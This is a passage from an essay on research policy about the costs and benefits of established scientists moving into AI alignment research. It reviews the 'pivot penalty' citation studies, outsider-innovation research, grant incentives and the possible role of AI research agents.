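Defenders of the field's separateness can reply that it let researchers ask questions academia ignored. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe", which fits Hadfield-Menell's memory of peer review in 2015. One Transformer reader replied to the essay that most MATS participants do publish at major conferences, and that the exceptions work on topics that don't interest academics. Another thought the criticism was a few years out of date and doubted that academia was any less insular. A less sympathetic reader argued that a closed field gains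 speed and confidence but gets worse at detecting its errors.

I find both sides persuasive because they are talking about different stages of research. Isolation helped MIRI choose an unfashionable question about shutdown, but it did nothing to help SAE researchers check their results. This suggests a division of labour in which people who start from the safety problem choose the question, and established researchers supply the methods and their knowledge of how those methods have failed. A contributor to the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety* adds that some safety projects clearly suit universities and others clearly don't, so not every project needs academic researchers.

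Some interpretability researchers from AI labs and universities already work together. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, who wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), came from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and elsewhere. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the clash between the two interpretability communities eventually led both to re-examine and combine their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) were more cautious. They saw veteran academics speaking at mechanistic workshops, but the newcomers still avoided the specialised language conferences. They also suspected that many academics had adopted the word "mechanistic" because students and funders liked it. Academics who only relabel their work have not joined the safety researchers' project and will keep choosing their old questions.

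Established researchers are most useful when they join early. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one GPU. Anyone who remembered the disputes over probes could have proposed the same comparison in 2023, before Anthropic and others used far more computing power to train dictionaries with millions of features.

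## What studies of scientists who change field have found

The well-known cases of researchers moving into alignment are a poor sample, because those who achieved nothing seldom leave papers that anyone discusses. Large studies of scientists give a better idea of what usually happens. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, analysed 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1980 to 2015. They found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less likely their new work is to be widely cited.

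### Measuring the distance of a move

Hill and colleagues judge a move by the journals that a paper cites. They count how often the new paper cites each journal, do the same for everything its author published in the previous three years, and compare the two lists:

$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{new}} \cdot R_{\text{old}}}{\|R_{\text{new}}\|\,\|R_{\text{old}}\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The pivot size Φ is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them.

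Suppose a complexity theorist's recent papers cite a theory journal 80 times and a cryptography journal 60 times. Her first alignment paper cites the theory journal 6 times and a machine-learning journal 8 times. Only the theory journal is on both lists, so

$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{6 \times 80}{10 \times 100} = 0.52$$

where 10 and 100 are the lengths of the two arrows.

Hill and colleagues illustrate the scale with three people who published on COVID-19 in 2020. A virologist who had studied a coronavirus in camels scored 0.18. A vaccine researcher who had worked on HIV and influenza scored 0.51. A researcher who had modelled urban crime, and then published on forecasting the spread of the pandemic, scored 0.95.

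That last researcher may not have left any methods behind. One of the earlier papers used self-exciting processes, statistical models in which each event makes another more likely, and these models suit infections as well as burglaries. The measure tracks what a researcher reads and cites, so taking up a distant problem can count as a large move whether the researcher keeps a familiar method or gives it up. The pivot penalty therefore shows the loss of citations a professor should expect from moving to a distant problem, but it can't show whether she would lose more by keeping her method or giving it up.

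### How citations fall with distance

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. A straight line fitted to papers from 2010 gives roughly

$$P(\text{hit}) \approx 0.091 - 0.069\,\Phi$$

A paper with a Φ of 0, which doesn't move at all from its author's earlier work, has about a 9.1% chance of being a hit. The chance is 5.5% for the theorist's paper and 2.2% for a paper with a Φ of 1. Switching to a new broad field typically raises Φ from 0.5 to 0.7, which Hill and colleagues say cuts the chance of a hit by about 2 percentage points, or 40%. The line for 2010 implies a smaller drop of about 1.4 points.

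Papers further from a scientist's earlier work are also less likely to be published. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 (papers posted before peer review). Almost all of those closest to their authors' earlier work were published within five years, compared with two-thirds of the most distant.

The penalty has grown over the past five decades, including in 88% of the 153 scientific fields that Hill and colleagues could test. They found the same trend in patents. One plausible reason is that newcomers have more to learn as a field accumulates knowledge. If so, the penalty should be smaller in a field as young as alignment, but nobody has tested this.

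Only ten of the 153 fields showed no penalty, and together they account for 0.18% of papers. The three largest are small branches of computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware. Hill and colleagues suspect that their measure works badly for these fields. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and the database treats each year's proceedings as a separate journal. Someone who cites a conference's 2019 papers and then its 2020 papers can therefore appear to have moved without changing subject. The larger computing fields show the usual penalty, but for the same reason it is hard to know how far a machine-learning researcher has moved.

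A reviewer for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes evaluations of research, also questioned the use of journals and thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. But Hill and colleagues still found a penalty when they repeated the calculation with 154 broad fields instead of journals.

### Whether movers are different people

Scientists who change field may differ from those who stay. Some move because their old work was going badly, and their next papers might have done poorly in any field. Hill and colleagues addressed this by comparing each author's papers with one another.

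| Comparison | Change in the chance of a hit when Φ goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| All authors' papers, 2005 to 2010 | −7.5 points |
| Each author's own papers | −4.1 points |
| Each author's own papers in the same journal | −3.1 points |
| Authors who had repeatedly cited a paper that was later retracted | −19.1 points |

Almost half of the raw penalty disappears in the second row, so that part has more to do with who moves than with the effect of moving. A newcomer's paper may do badly only because readers of an unfamiliar journal don't know her name, so the third row holds readership roughly constant. This removes a quarter of the remaining penalty.

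The last row comes from a natural experiment. Hill and colleagues studied scientists who had repeatedly cited one of 13,455 retracted papers but had not written it. The retraction pushed these scientists away from their old line of work through no choice of their own. Compared with similar authors, their Φ rose by 0.037 and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 points. Dividing the second number by the first gives the 19 points in the table.

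That division assumes that the retraction hurt them only by making them move, which is doubtful because a scientist whose sources have been discredited may lose readers even if she stays put. Hill and colleagues ran a smaller version with 843 people who had relied on psychology findings that failed to replicate. There the same division implies that a full move lowers the chance of a hit by 112 points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but it suggests that something besides distance lowered their chances. The 3 to 4 points in the middle rows are probably a better guide for a professor who chooses to move.

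### Seniority, teams and grants

Seniority doesn't remove the penalty. Across all authors, the penalty grows by about 0.1 points for each year since a researcher's first publication. Hill and colleagues call this small, although over twenty years it increases the penalty by about a third. When they compared each author's own papers, among people who had published equally often, the penalty was instead smaller later in a career. It was 5.0 points in the first three years and 3.1 points after ten, though the difference is within the margin of error.

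Other studies suggest that experienced researchers lose less by changing field. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that a researcher who specialises one standard deviation more gets about 26% more citations per paper. This reward shrinks over a career, but it did not turn negative at any stage in the data. According to *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists changed topic less often than others in their first twelve years and more often afterwards. That may only mean that success gives people the freedom to explore.

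Students who follow a professor into a new field may also be at a disadvantage. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined applicants to doctoral programmes, about 15% of whom were admitted. An average-sized change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points. The drop was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender in the new field, though on the main measure this difference could be due to chance. A professor who already has contacts in alignment might therefore reduce this disadvantage for her students.

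Hill and colleagues found that larger teams and teams with new members did better overall, but within every kind of team, papers that moved further from the researchers' earlier work did worse. This held with and without grant support. Grants went mostly to small moves, so people who moved a long way often did so without funding for it.

### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 gave scientists in almost every field a reason to change direction at the same time. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers on it from 2020. These papers had not had time to build up citations, so the researchers judged each one by how often its journal had published highly cited papers in the past.

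Pandemic papers did better on average than other papers that year, but the further their authors had moved, the worse they did. In more than 80% of fields, the scientists who wrote about the pandemic were older and had a stronger citation record than those who did not, which is relevant to recruiting senior people. They also worked in teams that were 28% larger than normal for their field, often with people they had never published with. The penalty for moving further remained despite these advantages.

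However, larger moves went with lower impact in only 60% of fields for pandemic papers, compared with about 90% for papers on other subjects in 2020. An urgent new problem may reduce the disadvantage of moving far from one's earlier work in some fields, perhaps because nobody has a long head start. Alignment resembles the pandemic in that respect, but it has no equivalent of the viral genome, which everyone could download, or of the vaccine trials, which showed who was right.

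### When outsiders did better

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that outsiders can have an advantage. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, usually around the age of 60, with similar subfields whose stars survived. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more, by 8.6% on average in an earlier version of the study. The newcomers came mostly from other fields, cited different literature and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers.

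Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars, who had not usually kept them away by controlling grants or journals. Most of the new entry came where the star had been especially accomplished. A summary of the earlier version by Azoulay and colleagues adds that the newcomers often took on the field's mainstream questions with ideas from elsewhere. This resembles bringing a method to a question that others have already judged important.

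The study also suggests a risk in recruiting famous people. If an eminent professor moves into alignment and brings her favourite question, younger researchers may hesitate to say that it is the wrong one. Azoulay and colleagues studied the life sciences, where small, close-knit subfields are the norm, and they caution against applying their results elsewhere. Alignment has such subfields too, but that similarity doesn't show that the results apply to it.

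In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 problems that companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories. The companies posted them on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could submit a solution for a prize, typically about $25,000. Outsiders solved 49 of them. For example, a protein crystallographer used methods that were routine in her field to explain a toxicology result that the company's own specialists could not.

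Jeppesen and Lakhani asked the entrants how far each problem lay from their expertise, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each step further away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, so someone at 7 had odds about a fifth higher than someone at 1. The evidence is thin, since only 39 of the 320 people whose answers they analysed had won, and the result was weaker when they left out people who had worked in teams. Entrants also chose their own problems, so those who submitted solutions to problems far from their expertise probably had good reason to think their method would work. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that success would fall again at greater distances.

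About 72% of winners based their solution at least partly on something that they or others had already developed, so they succeeded by finding a problem that fitted an existing tool. But an open contest needs a clear test of success. The companies had one, because they could check whether a chemical stayed stable or a method worked. Alignment often lacks such a test, so a contest would reward people for whatever the judges could check.

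*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which studied machine-learning researchers before and after neural networks took over the field, provides the closest evidence to AI itself. After 2013, researchers who stuck to their earlier directions published more papers but had less influence, and the gap widened gradually over the decade. Many of those who adapted would count as movers in Hill and colleagues' study. The two results can both be true, because moving lowers a researcher's impact on average, but staying lowers it more when the old direction is losing its value. A professor who thinks her method is about to become obsolete therefore has reason to give the pivot penalty less weight than one whose method still works.

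### What it costs to redirect scientists

Funders can pay scientists to change field, but it is expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health invited proposals on particular topics. According to ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, he measured how close each scientist was to a topic by comparing the words in their published abstracts with those in the invitation. Scientists mostly applied when the topic was already close to their work.

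Myers concluded that even a small change of direction takes a lot of money. According to an early draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a "qualitatively small difference". Biomedical laboratories are expensive, so a theorist who needs only time and a few students should cost far less to move. The published version also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

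By comparison, UK AISI's first round of grants averaged roughly £450,000 per project. AISI could offer less partly because it wrote alignment questions in the language of each discipline, which reduced the distance researchers had to move. But a researcher who needs little persuasion to accept a question may have had to change very little to answer it, which makes drift more likely.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, wrote that he knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders almost always expect results. For a professor moving into alignment, a grant for a year of reading and working with safety researchers, with no papers due, might be more useful than a larger one for a project she has to design before she understands the problem.

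### How far this applies to alignment

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement on researchers who moved into alignment. The general findings need careful interpretation here, mainly because citations do not measure safety value. When a field drifts towards legacy questions, as research on tiny pixel changes did, papers on those questions get the citations, so a researcher who leaves for a more important problem may be cited less because she made the right choice.

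The main data also end in 2015, before most of the work described here, and they describe averages. Going by the line for 2010, 1,000 papers that each made a full move would still produce about 22 hits, compared with 91 for 1,000 papers that stayed put. Alignment may depend on a few very good ideas, and an outsider could easily have one of them. But the data don't suggest that large moves improve the chance of exceptional success. The tenth of papers with the smallest moves were three to seven times as likely as the tenth with the largest moves to reach each citation threshold from the top 10% to the top 0.1%.

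The Alignment Project could make a better study possible. UK AISI funded 60 projects and turned down 41 shortlisted applications. In a few years, someone could compare the two groups by asking expert reviewers, without telling them which projects had won funding, whether each result would change what a developer does. The original reviewers presumably chose the better applications, so the comparison would overstate the effect of the grants. But it would measure something closer to safety than citations do, and it could record separately who had kept an old method and who had dropped it.

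### Whether AI agents make it cheaper to leave a method

All of these disadvantages could change if AI agents, systems that carry out research tasks with little supervision, can supply the expertise that a newcomer lacks. A complexity theorist could then have an agent run the experiments that a safety question needs, and would no longer be limited to questions she can answer by proof.

Agents may not remove the penalty for changing field. Human colleagues already supply missing expertise, yet Hill and colleagues found that the penalty persisted in large teams and in teams with new members. If part of the penalty comes from not knowing which questions matter, or which results will fool an inexperienced reader, an agent that runs experiments quickly won't remove that part. An agent is always available, though, and a theorist may ask it questions she would be embarrassed to ask a colleague.

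Agents also make staying in a field more productive. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study by James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues, who looked for signs of AI use in 41 million papers. Scientists who had used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who had not, but AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The comparison can't show that the tools caused the difference, since ambitious people may be quicker to adopt them. But a scientist who can write three papers with her old method in the time one used to take has less reason to leave it.

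In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study of automated alignment researchers (AI agents that do alignment research) that also involved 28 human researchers. It did not test whether such agents make it easier for experts to give up their own methods. A direct test would recruit experts from several older fields, set them the same safety problem, and give agents to a randomly chosen half. Safety researchers would judge the results without knowing who had used agents. The organisers should also record which methods people chose, because experts with agents might just apply their old methods faster.
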